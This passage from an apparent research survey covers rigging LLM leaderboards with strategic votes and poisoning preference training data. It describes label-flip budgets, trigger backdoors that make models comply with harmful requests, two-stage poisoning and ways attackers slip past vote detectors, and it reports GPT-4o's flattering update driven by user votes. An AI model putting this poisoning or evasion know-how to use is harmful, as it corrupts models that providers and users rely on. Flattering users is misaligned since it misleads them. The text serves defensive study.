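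Entering a candidate for this purpose is called strategic nomination. On a model leaderboard, a developer could do it by submitting copies of any model that usually loses to the developer's own model and beats the rival's. In strategic voting, the other classic tactic, A's supporters rank B below C to take a point away from B, even though they think B is better. The four fake votes for C over B did the same. Political scientists have documented both tactics in Kiribati, which uses the Borda count for some of its elections. A different voting rule could make both tactics less effective but could not rule out strategic voting. The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved in 1973 that under any rule with at least three possible outcomes, unless one person decides the result, some voter will sometimes do better by voting insincerely.

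Fleisig and colleagues add strategic prompting, a tactic that ordinary elections don't have. Attackers ask only questions that favor the model they want to promote, such as those in a language it handles unusually well, and then vote for whichever answer is better. Each vote is sincere, but it still counts as injected feedback because the attackers chose the questions to steer the ranking.

Fleisig and colleagues tested the three tactics on a public set of just over 100,000 votes on 55 models. They allowed the attacker up to 10,000 extra votes, or ten copies of an existing model together with its record of battles:

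- Strategic voting raised a model by up to 20 places when the attacker recalculated the scores before each vote. A quicker rule, which votes for the target if it is present and otherwise for the weaker model, achieved up to 15.
- Strategic nomination raised a model by up to 15 places, taking one from 19th to fourth.
- Strategic prompting also achieved up to 15. One model rose from 33rd to 18th through prompts in Hungarian.
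- Nomination followed by prompting raised a model by up to 45 places. This combination did not include strategic voting.

Each of these results is for the model that was easiest to move. The average model gained fewer than three places from nomination, and only nine gained more than ten from nomination and prompting together. Strategic voting had a broader effect, raising 23 of the 55 models by more than ten places. The models that moved furthest tended to sit just below a cluster of others with slightly higher scores, so a small gain in score moved them up many places. The changes in score were less dramatic than the changes in rank.

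The voting results also assume that the attacker can tell which models are answering. In a separate test, Fleisig and colleagues identified most models with published weights more than 80% of the time, but three GPT models only 40–50% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. An attacker using strategic prompting doesn't need to identify the models. Filtering out odd clusters of Hungarian prompts would not be enough to stop this attack, because models could still gain up to 14 places when the researchers sorted prompts by traits such as whether they involved mathematics or creativity.

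Rankings can also shift without an attacker. Fleisig and colleagues removed whole families of models from the data and found that a family's presence could move the other models by up to four places relative to one another. Some of this shift came from having fewer votes, but for several families it was larger than removing the same number of random battles could produce.

### Larger leaderboards

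A gain of two or three places typically took fewer than 2,000 strategic votes, or 2% of the total. Fleisig and colleagues repeated the tests on datasets from a quarter to twice the original size, and found that the same share of votes produced about the same rise. The number of fake votes an attacker needs therefore grows in proportion to the number of honest ones. Arena's main text leaderboard has more than five million votes, so 2% would be about 100,000. Its specialised leaderboards, such as those for code and search, are much closer in size to the test data.

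Khosravi and Huo (2026) find the same proportion in *Certified Corruption Budgets*, which calculates how many forged votes a claim such as "A is better than B" is guaranteed to withstand. Suppose A has won 60% of its votes against B. If the two were really equal, an attacker would have had to forge a fifth of all those votes to produce that record, since one fifth plus half of the remaining four fifths is 60%. With enough data, the claim therefore withstands almost one forged vote for every five votes on the pair, but only half as many flipped votes.

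Khosravi and Huo applied this to 1.8 million Arena votes from 2023 and 2024. The result would withstand about 1,300 to 2,000 forged votes for pairs of clearly unequal models, and about 200 for the closest of the four pairs they followed. When they required the guarantee to cover every pair on the leaderboard at once, they could not certify that GPT-4o was better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These guarantees use only the votes in which the two models met, so they don't cover an attacker who changes the Bradley–Terry order by voting on other pairs.

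Ordinary confidence intervals offer much less protection, because their calculation assumes that every vote is honest, so fake votes narrow them just as real ones do. Khosravi and Huo replayed three close contests and added a burst of forged votes for the slightly worse model. With 100 forged votes, the usual intervals showed the worse model as better in 40% of runs, and with 400 they did so in practically all of them.

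### Removing a few honest votes

First place can also depend on a few genuine votes. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, looked for the smallest number of votes whose removal would change the leader. In a set of 57,477 Arena votes, removing two was enough. GPT-4-1106-preview was second, behind another preview version of GPT-4. It had lost one battle to the model in 43rd place and another to the model in 45th, and removing those two votes put it first.

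Nobody could test every possible group of votes, so the researchers estimate how much each vote affects the gap between two models, remove the most influential ones and refit the scores. The refit proves that removing those votes changes the leader, but a smaller group might also be enough. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) extended the method to flipped and added votes. Its search for deletions was less thorough than that of Huang, Shen and colleagues, and found a set of five that changed the leader where theirs had found a set of two. The table gives the smallest number of changes that each team found would replace the leader.

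| Dataset | Votes | Deleted (Huang, Shen and colleagues) | Flipped (Oyarhoseini and colleagues) | Added (Oyarhoseini and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena sample | 57,477 | 2 | 3 | 9 |
| Vision Arena (questions about images) | 29,845 | 28 | 25 | none found |
| WebDev Arena (building web pages) | 10,501 | 18 | 12 | none found |
| MT-bench (80 fixed questions, expert judges) | 3,355 | 92 | 46 | none found |

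The last column matters most for fake votes, because an outsider can add votes but can't delete or flip other people's. In three of the four datasets, the search found no set of additions that changed the leader within its limit of 5% of the votes, though the method is approximate and may have missed one. In the Arena sample, nine additions were enough, but the search used all the existing votes and could pick any pair of models, while a visitor to the site can't see those votes or choose the pair. The small numbers for that sample mostly reflect how close the top two models were.

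A stricter test requires the new order to hold after allowing for statistical uncertainty. Oyarhoseini and colleagues found that meeting it took about 13 times as many changes on average. In the Arena sample, one flip swapped the models ranked 22nd and 23rd, but separating their confidence intervals in the new order took 12.

Huang, Shen and colleagues asked a strong language model about the votes behind the two deleted defeats, and it predicted that a typical user would have voted the other way both times. The votes may have been slips or minority judgements. An operator who cleaned up a leaderboard by discarding votes that were too surprising would tend to remove votes like these, and in a race this close, removing them would decide the winner.

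### Manipulation of the real leaderboard

The researchers in these studies simulated all the rank changes on past votes to avoid damaging a live ranking. Huang, Nasr and colleagues reported their attack to the platform in August 2024. Their January 2025 paper includes a note from the platform that it knew of no attempt to manipulate its leaderboard. The site already had bot detection and rate limits and was adding logins, so a real attack would have cost more than the simulated one. But this team and Min's both found that careful attackers could evade the tested detectors, so the platform might have missed an attempt.

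Claims of real attacks are hard to check from outside. Reddit users argued over a voting platform's reply to someone who said they had carried out an attack and described it in detail. The writer gwern pointed out that the platform had said only that attackers might not notice when it filtered out their votes, and that it would publish a test showing that such attacks fail. It had not said that it blocked the attack.

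In the best-documented case of gaming, which did not involve fake votes, Meta entered a version of Llama 4 in April 2025 that it had customised to appeal to human voters. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), Arena said that Meta should have made the customisation clearer and that Arena was changing its policies as a result. Arena also released more than 2,000 of the model's battles for the public to inspect. Its current policy, last updated on 30 April 2026, requires developers to confirm in writing that a model tested before release is identical to the one they intend to publish. Under the policy, Arena also removes a model from the leaderboard if the public can't use it within two weeks of the score's release.

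Developers have also tested many private versions of a model, 27 in one case, and published only the best score. After criticism of this practice, Arena said it would state explicitly that every developer may test several versions, and argued that the resulting bias disappears quickly as new votes come in. In one variant of Khosravi and Huo's calculation, picking the best of 27 versions weakens a claim about as much as 35 forged votes would.

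## How much poisoned feedback changes a reward model or a language model?

A fake vote on a leaderboard changes only the contestants' rankings, but a false comparison in training data affects how a reward model or language model treats similar text as well as the texts compared. An attacker can therefore target anything from a single sentence to the model's overall behaviour. Researchers call this tampering with training data "poisoning". Published estimates of how much poisoning an attacker needs range from about 90 flipped labels to more pairs than the dataset contains. They vary so widely mainly because the attackers have different goals and face different amounts of relevant honest data.

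### What one flipped label does

Yang and colleagues analyse label flips in DPO for log-linear models, where the mathematics is simplest. A log-linear model describes each answer by a list of numbers, called features, and scores the answer by multiplying each feature by a weight and adding the products. Training changes only the weights. Real language models also learn their features, so the findings apply to them only approximately.

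Take a record in which answer A beat answer B. Let Δψ be the features of A minus the features of B, θ the current weights, and θ_ref the weights of the reference model. The gap between the two answers' DPO scores is

m = β · (θ − θ_ref) · Δψ

The gradient of the loss gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and training moves the weights the opposite way. For this one record the gradient is

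−β · (1 − σ(m)) · Δψ if A won, and +β · σ(m) · Δψ if B won.

The factors 1 − σ(m) and σ(m) are the forces with which the record pushes in the two cases, and they always add up to one. If an attacker turns A's win into a win for B, the gradient changes by

β · σ(m) · Δψ + β · (1 − σ(m)) · Δψ = β · Δψ

and the model's current opinion of the two answers has dropped out. Suppose the model gives A a 75% chance of winning. The honest record pushes towards A with a force of 0.25 and the flipped one pushes towards B with a force of 0.75, a total change of 1. If the model thinks the answers equally good, the forces are 0.5 and 0.5, and the change is again 1.

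An attacker can therefore work out the effect of every flip before training starts. Yang and colleagues show that the same holds for a reward model with a linear score. In a neural network, the effect of a flip generally depends on the parameters, so it changes during training.

### How many flips a target needs

Suppose the attacker wants training to end at a particular set of weights. Training stops where the total gradient is zero, but at those weights the clean data give a nonzero gradient, g. Flipping a comparison adds a fixed vector to the gradient, and each comparison has its own vector and can be flipped at most once. The attacker has to find a set of flips whose vectors add up to −g.

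Yang and colleagues assume that the feature vector of an answer has a length of at most 1. The difference between two such vectors has a length of at most 2, so no arrow is longer than 2β. A chain of N arrows cannot reach further than 2βN, which gives

number of flips ≥ ‖g‖ / (2β)

where ‖g‖ is the length of g. If ‖g‖ is 20 and β is 0.1, each arrow covers at most 0.2 and the attacker needs at least 100 flips. An attacker content to leave a remaining gradient of length 2 needs at least 90.

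One hundred flips would be enough only if every arrow had the full length and pointed straight at the target. If the arrows were all at right angles to one another, 100 of them would reach a distance of only 0.2 × √100 = 2, and a distance of 20 would take 10,000. A dataset full of similar comparisons is therefore much easier to attack than a varied one of the same size. An attacker cannot reach some targets at all, because no combination of existing comparisons points towards them.

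A suitable set of flips can be hard to find even when one exists, so Yang and colleagues use two approximate search methods. With 50 comparisons from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, both methods found exactly the seven flips that the researchers had used to construct the target. Retraining on the altered labels moved the model's answer probabilities about 0.22 away from the clean model's, and in the same series of tests the distance from the intended model was about 0.01. The largest test had 401 comparisons, and all the targets were reachable because the researchers had built them from known flips. These results support the formula but do not show that an attacker could reach a target of their own choosing in a dataset of ordinary size.

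### The first experiments

The lowest figure for a reward model, 0.3% of labels, comes from a dataset with many similar comparisons. Wu and colleagues trained a reward model based on the language model LLaMA-7B on 30,000 pairs of answers, labelled by which was less harmful. Their attacker targeted the answer that a clean reward model scored lowest, and flipped the labels of pairs in which a similar answer had lost. Flipping about 90 labels made the new reward model score the target above every answer in the test. The reverse attack, which lowered the highest-scoring answer, worked just as well. Both times the reward model remained about as accurate on other pairs as before, so a routine accuracy check would not have caught the problem.

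Wu and colleagues attribute this mainly to repetition in the dataset. Many pairs share the same prompts and answers, so the attacker could find plenty of pairs close to the target. The attack needed more flipped labels in their other tests. With comparisons derived from Amazon product ratings, flipping 1% of the labels succeeded 60–70% of the time, and complete success required 5%. In two of three simulated robot-control tasks, the success rate was just over 50% even with 10% flipped. The 0.3% figure also comes from a single run, while the other experiments had five runs each. It concerns the score of one answer, and Wu and colleagues did not train a language model with the poisoned reward model.

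Other early work measured how poisoned feedback changed a language model's answers. In 2023 Javier Rando and Florian Tramèr planted a backdoor by adding a trigger to some prompts and swapping the preferred and rejected answers, so that the finished model would comply with harmful requests whenever the trigger appeared. They used a reward model and proximal policy optimization (PPO), then a common reinforcement-learning algorithm for RLHF. Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues report in *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?* (2025) that this attack required poisoning at least 4% of the data. The RankPoison attack, also from 2023, flipped labels to make a model write longer answers, which cost more to produce. Best-of-Venom (2024) instead injected new pairs, equal to 1–5% of the original dataset, which made models mention a chosen subject favourably or unfavourably. PoisonBench (2024) ran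 a common set of attacks on many models and found that larger ones were not reliably more resistant.

### Choosing which labels to flip

Pathmanathan and colleagues tried the backdoor attack on DPO. They used 42,537 pairs from Anthropic's harmlessness data and versions of Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma with about seven billion parameters each. In one version of the attack, they chose the pairs to poison at random. In the other, they first trained a model on the clean data, then poisoned the pairs in which that model most strongly favoured the recorded winner. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of the poisoned models' answers from 1 to 5. The table shows Llama 2's average ratings with the trigger present, after five passes through the training data.

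| Share of pairs poisoned | Chosen at random | Chosen by score gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.30 | 2.28 |
| 0.5% | 2.26 | 3.42 |
| 1% | 2.20 | 3.46 |
| 4% | 3.43 | 4.24 |
| 5% | 2.93 | 4.32 |

Flipping 0.5% of the data, or about 212 well-chosen pairs, did as much harm as flipping 4% at random. One possible reason is that flipping a pair with a large score gap pushes directly against what the model learned from honest raters. In the log-linear model, every flip shifts the gradient by β · Δψ, and a large score gap tends to mean that Δψ is long and points in the direction that clean training moved the weights.

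Pathmanathan and colleagues conclude that DPO is easier to poison than PPO, comparing their 0.5% poisoning rate for DPO with Rando and Tramèr's 4% for PPO. They did not run PPO, and their table shows that random poisoning of DPO also took about 4%. Careful selection of which examples to poison therefore accounts for most of the difference. DPO may still be easier to poison, since Rando and Tramèr tried a similar selection against PPO and found that it did not help.

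To select the best pairs, the attacker also needs the whole dataset and a copy of the model to train on it. An attacker without that model could use another, but the best pairs differ between models. Mistral and Gemma shared 22% of their top 0.5% of pairs, and Llama 2 shared almost none with either. A paid rater who sees only a few hundred tasks doesn't have the whole dataset and can't choose the pairs.

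Attacks without a trigger needed far more data. Flipping a selected 25% of the labels had about the same effect as flipping a random 50%, and backdoor attacks on randomly chosen pairs worked better than attacks without a trigger on selected pairs. Honest data doesn't contain the trigger, so the model learns how to respond to it only from the poisoned pairs. An attacker who wants the model to behave badly on ordinary prompts has to outweigh all the honest comparisons on similar prompts.

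Lower values of β made the models easier to poison. In practice, a low β lets training move the model further from its reference version, whether the comparisons are honest or poisoned. The greater vulnerability at low β can be consistent with the minimum of ‖g‖ / (2β), even though β is in the denominator, because ‖g‖ also depends on β. For a fixed change in the weights and small gaps in score, the part of g that comes from honest comparisons shrinks with the square of β, so that part of the minimum falls along with β.

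### Poisoning two stages of training

Developers usually collect data for different stages of training from different sources, and an attacker may have access to more than one source. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* tests the effect of poisoning both the first stage, in which the model learns from example answers, and the later stage, in which it learns from preferences. The experiments used Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion.

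The example answers included 4,500 refusals of harmful requests. Replacing 90 of these (2%) with compliant answers to prompts containing a trigger made the model comply with more than 90% of triggered requests. Clean preference training, with either DPO or PPO, then reduced that rate to almost zero. A developer who tested the model at that point would have concluded that the backdoor was gone.

But a small amount of poison in the preference data brought it back. For the smallest Qwen model under DPO, different ways of dividing the poison gave these success rates:

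| Refusal examples poisoned | Preference pairs poisoned | Success with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| up to 4% | none | 0% |
| none | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% |
| none | 2% | 100% |

The study describes the second and third rows as equal budgets, since both add up to 1.5%, but the two percentages refer to datasets of different sizes. Half a per cent of the refusals is only about 22 examples. If the preference data were the same 42,537 pairs that Pathmanathan and colleagues used, the divided attack, which was slightly more effective, would take about 450 poisoned examples, and the attack on preferences alone about 640.

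With PPO, poisoning 5% of the reward model's data had almost no effect by itself, and poisoning only the first stage also failed. Doing both produced a working backdoor in the larger models, though the smallest Qwen model resisted it. It is hard to reconcile the failure of the reward-model attack by itself with the 4% figure for Rando and Tramèr's attack. The models and training set-ups differed, and either difference could explain the discrepancy, so neither percentage is a safe threshold for PPO in general.

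The order of the stages also matters. A round of clean DPO between the poisoned first stage and a poisoned PPO stage suppressed the backdoor so thoroughly that PPO could not restore it. A backdoor planted during DPO persisted into PPO. In another test, two attackers used different triggers without knowing about each other. Each trigger had its own effect under DPO, but when both appeared in one prompt, the result was close to that of the later attacker's trigger alone.

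### What an ordinary user can do

The attackers described so far could edit labels or add finished examples. The user that Hillel and colleagues study can only prompt and vote, and needs prompts that produce the false answer sometimes but not always. If the model already gives that answer every time, upvoting it changes little. The researchers' prompts produced the false answer in 43% of attempts with GPT-5, 47% with Qwen 2.5 7B, and 68% with Zephyr 7B, the model they used for the main tests.

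They then trained Zephyr on 2,000 examples, 200 of them poisoned and the rest from UltraFeedback, a public collection of general feedback. In most tests they used Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO), which learns from single answers marked good or bad, like the thumbs-up and thumbs-down in a chatbot. After training, they tested the model with a choice between a true and a false answer to a question, and with an open question, where GPT-4o judged whether the reply contained the planted material.

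| Planted material | Training | False answer chosen from two | Planted material in open answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented animal | KTO | 51–65% (5% before) | no effect at this volume |
| False financial news | KTO | 81% (34% before) | no effect at this volume |
| Insecure code | KTO | 53% | 60% |
| Invented animal | DPO | 11% | 5% |

After the attack, the model chose the false statement about the invented animal 65% of the time when the attacker's prompts also contained the question the researchers would later ask, and 51% of the time when they did not. Random choice would give 50%, so at 51% the attack had removed the model's strong preference for the truth but had not made it prefer the falsehood. The figure was 97% when the researchers bypassed the user's limits and put the poisoned examples straight into the training data. The model's general knowledge hardly changed in any of these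 tests.

Hillel and colleagues added open questions in the 2026 version of their paper, and the results make the planted facts look less alarming. People rarely offer a chatbot two statements to choose from. When asked open questions about the animal or the financial news, the model went back to its earlier answers, even in a run where 2,000 of 5,000 examples were poisoned. Getting planted material into 16% of open answers took 5,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000. One person could cast a few hundred votes in a week or so, but supplying half of a provider's feedback would be much harder.

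Insecure code was much easier to plant. The attacker rewarded code that skipped the check on a website's identity, and 200 poisoned examples put that flaw into 60% of the model's solutions. The model could already write such code, so the votes only had to make it the usual choice. Hillel and colleagues suggest that feedback can bring out a habit the model already has more easily than it can overwrite something the model knows. If so, the most worrying users are those who reward bad practices already common on the internet.

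In their ICLR 2026 abstract, Hillel and colleagues say the weakness does not depend on the training method. The DPO results only partly support this. DPO picked up some of the planted material, but its 11% is far below the 51–65% for KTO on the same data. A provider's choice of method could therefore matter a good deal, although one small experiment is not enough to recommend DPO as a defence.

Hillel and colleagues also varied the amounts of poisoned and clean data in the financial-news test. The starting rate of 34% was high because small models tend to make things up when asked vague questions about markets. Success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and adding clean ones did little to reduce it. Both versions of the paper report a 73% success rate with 10,000 clean examples, but the 2025 version gives it for 1,000 poisoned examples and the 2026 version for a ratio of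 one to 100, which would mean only 100 poisoned examples. The figure of 1,000 is safer to rely on because the 2025 version reported results for 250 to 1,000 poisoned examples.

### A deployed model that votes helped to change

Some evidence suggests that users' votes can change how a commercial model behaves. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users and agree with them too readily. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. In May it explained that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery, and noted that users' votes can favour agreeable answers.

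Nobody attacked ChatGPT in this case. The votes were sincere and came from a very large number of people who mildly preferred responses that agreed with them, so the episode does not show how many votes a small group would need. OpenAI had also changed several things at once, so the votes' share of the effect is unknown. But the votes did reach the training of a widely used model, and they probably influenced its behaviour in a way that OpenAI had not intended and its pre-release checks had not stopped.

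### Does clean data dilute the poison?

If extra clean data does little to weaken an attack, a provider gains little protection from having many honest users. But theory seems to suggest that clean data does help. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who adds new pairs to an existing dataset, and its estimates of the number of pairs grow in proportion to the dataset's size. Yang and colleagues cite the paper as showing that the attacker needs this many.

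Nika and colleagues prove only an upper bound on the number of injected pairs an attack needs. That number, which grows with the dataset, is always enough, but they do not prove that fewer would fail. The bound can be very loose. For one of their results on reward models, with single answers instead of long sequences of actions and target weights of length 1, it comes to more than seven injected pairs for every clean one. The bound guarantees that the attack is possible but is a poor estimate of how many pairs it would need.

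They also prove a lower bound for DPO, a number below which the attack must fail. Leaving out rounding and a small allowance for error, it is

injected pairs ≥ (λ / 0.278) · d² − n

where n is the number of clean pairs, d is the distance between the attacker's target weights and those of the reference model, and λ is the strength of the term that holds the weights near the reference. With λ = 1 and d = 20, the first part is about 1,440. An attacker facing 1,000 clean pairs then needs at least 440 more. With 10,000 clean pairs the bound is negative and rules out nothing. It falls as the dataset grows because the proof allows for the possibility that the clean pairs already push towards the attacker's target. Real ones usually won't, but the theorem can't assume that. Between the two bounds, the theory leaves open how much protection clean data gives.

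The attackers' goals explain most of the remaining difference. Nika and colleagues analyse an attacker who wants to fix the model's entire policy, meaning the probability of every answer to every prompt. Hillel and colleagues' attacker wants only one claim about one subject. Yang and colleagues' account of label flips shows why the goal matters. At the weights that clean training would produce, the clean pairs' contributions to the gradient cancel out. Moving the weights to the attacker's target upsets that balance, but a clean pair's contribution changes only if the gap in score between its two answers changes. Pairs whose gap stays the same add nothing to the gradient that the attacker has to cancel, however many of them there are.

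Suppose a provider has 10,000 honest pairs, of which 100 concern a certain bank, and an attacker wants the model to speak badly of that bank. Roughly speaking, only those 100 pairs counteract the attacker's false ones. If the provider adds 10,000 pairs about cookery and travel, there are still only 100 about the bank. If it adds 10,000 with the same mix of subjects as before, there are 200, and the attacker needs about twice as many false pairs. If the attacker wants to change the model's answers on every subject, all the honest pairs counteract the false ones, so the number of false pairs needed grows with the size of the whole dataset. Leaderboards are closer to this second case because every vote affects the ranking, so the number of fake votes needed grows in proportion to the number of honest ones.

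A neural network does not separate subjects so completely, so some honest feedback about other banks, or about fairness in general, would probably help. Hillel and colleagues offer a similar explanation for their own result, but they did not test it. Their clean data was general feedback, with no honest votes added on the targeted question. Adding those votes would be an inexpensive test, and providers could use the result to decide whether to collect more feedback overall or more on the subjects attackers are likely to target.

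Nika and colleagues also conclude that DPO becomes harder to attack relative to RLHF as the attacker's target moves further from the reference model. This seems to contradict what Pathmanathan and colleagues found, but the theorem concerns a whole policy in a model with fixed features, and it is informative only if the target is far enough away or the clean dataset is small. A backdoor leaves the model's behaviour almost unchanged except on prompts with the trigger, so the theorem gives little reason to expect DPO to resist one, and the experiments are better evidence.

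### Current frontier models

The models trained in the experiments by Wu, Pathmanathan, Hillel and their colleagues, and in *Sequential Data Poisoning*, had between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters. GPT-5 was only tested to see whether a prompt could draw out the false answer, and was not trained on the resulting votes. These studies therefore don't directly measure the effect of poisoned feedback on the leading models of 2026, which are much larger and go through more stages of training.

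Model size could change the results in either direction. A larger model may have learned more facts, which would make it harder to train it to accept a false one. But in the two-stage experiments with PPO, the smallest model resisted the backdoor and the larger ones kept it. Larger models also follow instructions more precisely, so a user can more easily get the answer they intend to reward.

Providers' own procedures matter just as much, but less is known about them. Companies may filter votes, limit how many they use from each account, or combine them with other reward signals. Hillel and colleagues say they could not evaluate such safeguards. Pathmanathan and colleagues found that their poisoned pairs got past several standard filters.

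The most useful missing measurement is whether the success of a narrow attack on a large model depends on the number of false votes or on their share. Suppose a provider trains on ten million votes. If the number matters, a few hundred false votes could be enough, and one persistent user could cast them. If the share matters and the attacker needs 0.5%, that is 50,000 votes, which would take an organised campaign with many accounts.

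## How are comparisons and raters that conflict with the consensus detected?

An attack may take a few hundred false votes or tens of thousands, and the operator has to find them among honest ones. Most detectors check for conflict with the consensus, either in single comparisons or in everything a rater has submitted.

### Surprising votes

The surprise of a comparison is its logistic loss, −log of the probability that the fitted scores gave to the recorded result. The operator fits the scores to earlier votes, so the vote under test cannot influence them. A win over a 75% favourite has a surprise of 1.39, a win over a 90% favourite 2.30, and a win over a 99% favourite 4.61.

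Min and colleagues turned this idea into a filter for leaderboards. It discards a vote if the losing model's predicted win rate was above a threshold τ, which caps the surprise of the remaining votes at −log(1 − τ). On Arena's scale, a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, so the filter can discard votes only between models more than 382 points apart when τ = 0.9, or more than 147 points apart when τ = 0.7.

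In the simulated attacks on past Arena votes, voting in every battle raised the target by about ten places without the filter, nine or ten with τ = 0.9, and six or seven with τ = 0.7. When attackers voted only on the target, it gained five places at 0.9 and three at 0.7. The filter lets through every false vote on a closely matched pair and every false vote for a favourite, and both kinds can help an attacker.

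The filter also biases the votes that remain. If a 75% favourite meets the same opponent 100 more times, a threshold of 0.7 removes all of the 25 or so honest upsets, so every remaining new vote is for the favourite. A single upset is weak evidence of an attack because honest votes include some upsets. An unusual number of them from one rater is stronger evidence.

### A rater's agreement rate

The simplest measure of a rater is the share of comparisons on which they chose the consensus favourite. The operator needs to know what share to expect, because even careful raters often go against the consensus on close pairs. If p is the favourite's predicted win rate on each pair, then for an honest rater

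expected agreements = Σ p

standard deviation = √( Σ p(1 − p) )

Suppose a rater has judged 40 pairs, and an honest rater has a 75% chance of choosing the consensus favourite in each. An honest rater would agree with the consensus on 30 pairs on average, with a standard deviation of √(40 × 0.75 × 0.25) = 2.74. This rater agreed on 18, which is 4.4 standard deviations below that average. Only about one honest rater in 20,000 would agree on 18 or fewer.

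The count doesn't show why the rate is low. Someone clicking at random would agree on about 20 pairs, so 18 is consistent with a spammer. But a careful rater who rejects the consensus on only some pairs could also agree on 18, whether they reject it because they are paid to or because their taste differs. Short records are also less informative. Agreement on 9 of 20 such pairs is the same 45% rate, but only 3.1 standard deviations low.

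The agreement rate gives every disagreement the same weight, although some are much odder than others. Raters should agree more often when two items are further apart in the ranking. *Identifying Terms and Conditions Important to Consumers using Crowdsourcing* (2021), which had crowd workers compare statements from companies' terms and conditions, used this expected pattern to check the quality of its data. An operator can apply the same idea to one rater by calculating the correlation between score gaps and choices. For each pair, let x be the score of the left item minus that of the right one, and let y be 1 if the rater chose the left item and −1 if they chose the right. Then

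r = Σ (x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √( Σ (x − x̄)² · Σ (y − ȳ)² )

where x̄ and ȳ are the rater's averages. An attentive rater who shares the consensus has a clearly positive r, a random clicker has an r near zero, and a rater who consistently reverses the consensus has a negative one. A slip on a close pair barely lowers r, while a vote against a strong favourite lowers it a lot.

### The likelihood test

Huang, Nasr and colleagues propose a more formal test in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*. It has four steps:

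1. Use past votes to estimate how likely an ordinary user is to cast each possible vote.
2. Multiply together the probabilities of the votes that the suspected user cast. This gives the likelihood L, from which the operator calculates T = −2 ln L.
3. Simulate many honest users who cast the same number of votes, and calculate T for each of them.
4. Find the share of simulated users whose T is at least as high as the real user's. This share is the p-value, and the operator flags the user if it is below 0.01.

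For the 40 pairs above, the rater who agreed on 18 would have a T of 71, and one who agreed on 30 would have a T of 45. The simulation shows how much T varies by chance, so the operator can judge whether 71 is unusual. The test assumes that votes are independent and that honest users have similar preferences.

On Arena data, the test detected attackers who always voted for their target and voted at random in other battles. Min and colleagues found that it also detected attackers who used past votes to choose the result that would most help their target in every battle, but these attackers could hide by mixing in a modest share of ordinary-looking votes. The test had trouble detecting attackers who used the public scores to choose results, even when they mixed in no ordinary-looking votes.

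Huang, Nasr and colleagues also designed a version for attackers who try to blend in by copying the public leaderboard. The operator adds random noise to the published scores, keeps the true ones private, and calculates

Λ = P(votes | published scores) / P(votes | true scores)

An honest user judges the answers directly, so their votes should fit the true scores better. An attacker who copies the leaderboard also copies its errors, which raises Λ. In the experiments, adding more noise made these attackers easier to detect, but it also put more models in the wrong place on the public leaderboard.

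### Estimating reliability and scores together

All of these tests take the consensus as given, even though unreliable raters helped to set it. Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, avoid this by estimating the raters' reliability and the items' scores together. Their method, Crowd-BT, extends the Bradley–Terry model by giving each rater a reliability η, which is the probability that the rater's answer matches the true preference:

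P(rater prefers A to B) = η · σ(s(A) − s(B)) + (1 − η) · σ(s(B) − s(A))

Suppose A has a 75% chance of beating B. A rater with η = 1 chooses A 75% of the time, as in the ordinary model. A rater with η = 0.5 chooses A half the time whatever the scores are, so their votes don't affect the fit. A rater with η = 0 chooses A 25% of the time, and the model counts each of their votes for A as an honest vote for B.

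Crowd-BT can therefore use votes that an agreement filter would discard. If a worker misreads the instructions and always picks the easier text instead of the harder one, their answers are as informative as a careful worker's once the model reverses them. The same applies to an attacker who reverses every answer.

The model also limits the effect of extreme upsets. In the plain Bradley–Terry model, an upset pushes the scores with a force of 0.75 when the favourite leads by 1.1, and 0.98 when it leads by 4. In this model, the forces for a rater with η = 0.9 are 0.50 and 0.12. At the larger gap, a mistake by the rater is much more likely than a real win for the underdog, so the vote is weak evidence about the items.

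The fitting algorithm starts with η = 1 for every rater and fits the scores, which gives the ordinary Bradley–Terry result. It then holds the scores fixed and finds the reliability η that makes each rater's votes most probable. It refits the scores with these reliabilities and repeats the two steps until the values settle. An item that won every comparison would get an infinite score, so Chen and colleagues add a virtual item and give every real item one win and one loss against it.

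The procedure can settle on a poor solution if its starting values are badly chosen. Chen and colleagues recommend starting with η = 1 only if the average rater is better than a random clicker. Otherwise, they recommend starting from each rater's score on test pairs with known answers. If no expert is available to supply the answers, the operator can use pairs judged by more than ten raters, at least 90% of whom agree.

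Chen and colleagues tested Crowd-BT on simulated data and on real judgements, including which of two texts was harder to read. Allowing for raters' reliability improved the rankings. Their method for choosing which rater should judge which pair next reached 90% of the best accuracy for 3% of the full labelling cost. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) still includes Crowd-BT among its methods for pooling judgements, along with newer ones that give nearly random raters little influence.

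Crowd-BT assumes that a rater is as likely to slip on an easy pair as on a hard one. Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, use a model in which reliability multiplies the gap instead:

P(rater prefers A to B) = σ(β · (s(A) − s(B)))

Here β is 1 for an ideal rater, 0 for a random clicker and −1 for a rater who reverses everything. On a pair with a gap of 4, a Crowd-BT rater with η = 0.9 and a rater with β = 0.5 both choose the lower-scoring item about 12% of the time. If the gap doubles to 8, the Crowd-BT rater still does so 10% of the time, but the other rater only 2%. The newer model better describes someone who finds close calls difficult, while Crowd-BT better describes someone who occasionally hits the wrong button.

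With the scores held fixed, each rater's β has a simple formula:

β = Σ d / (2 · Σ κ · d²)

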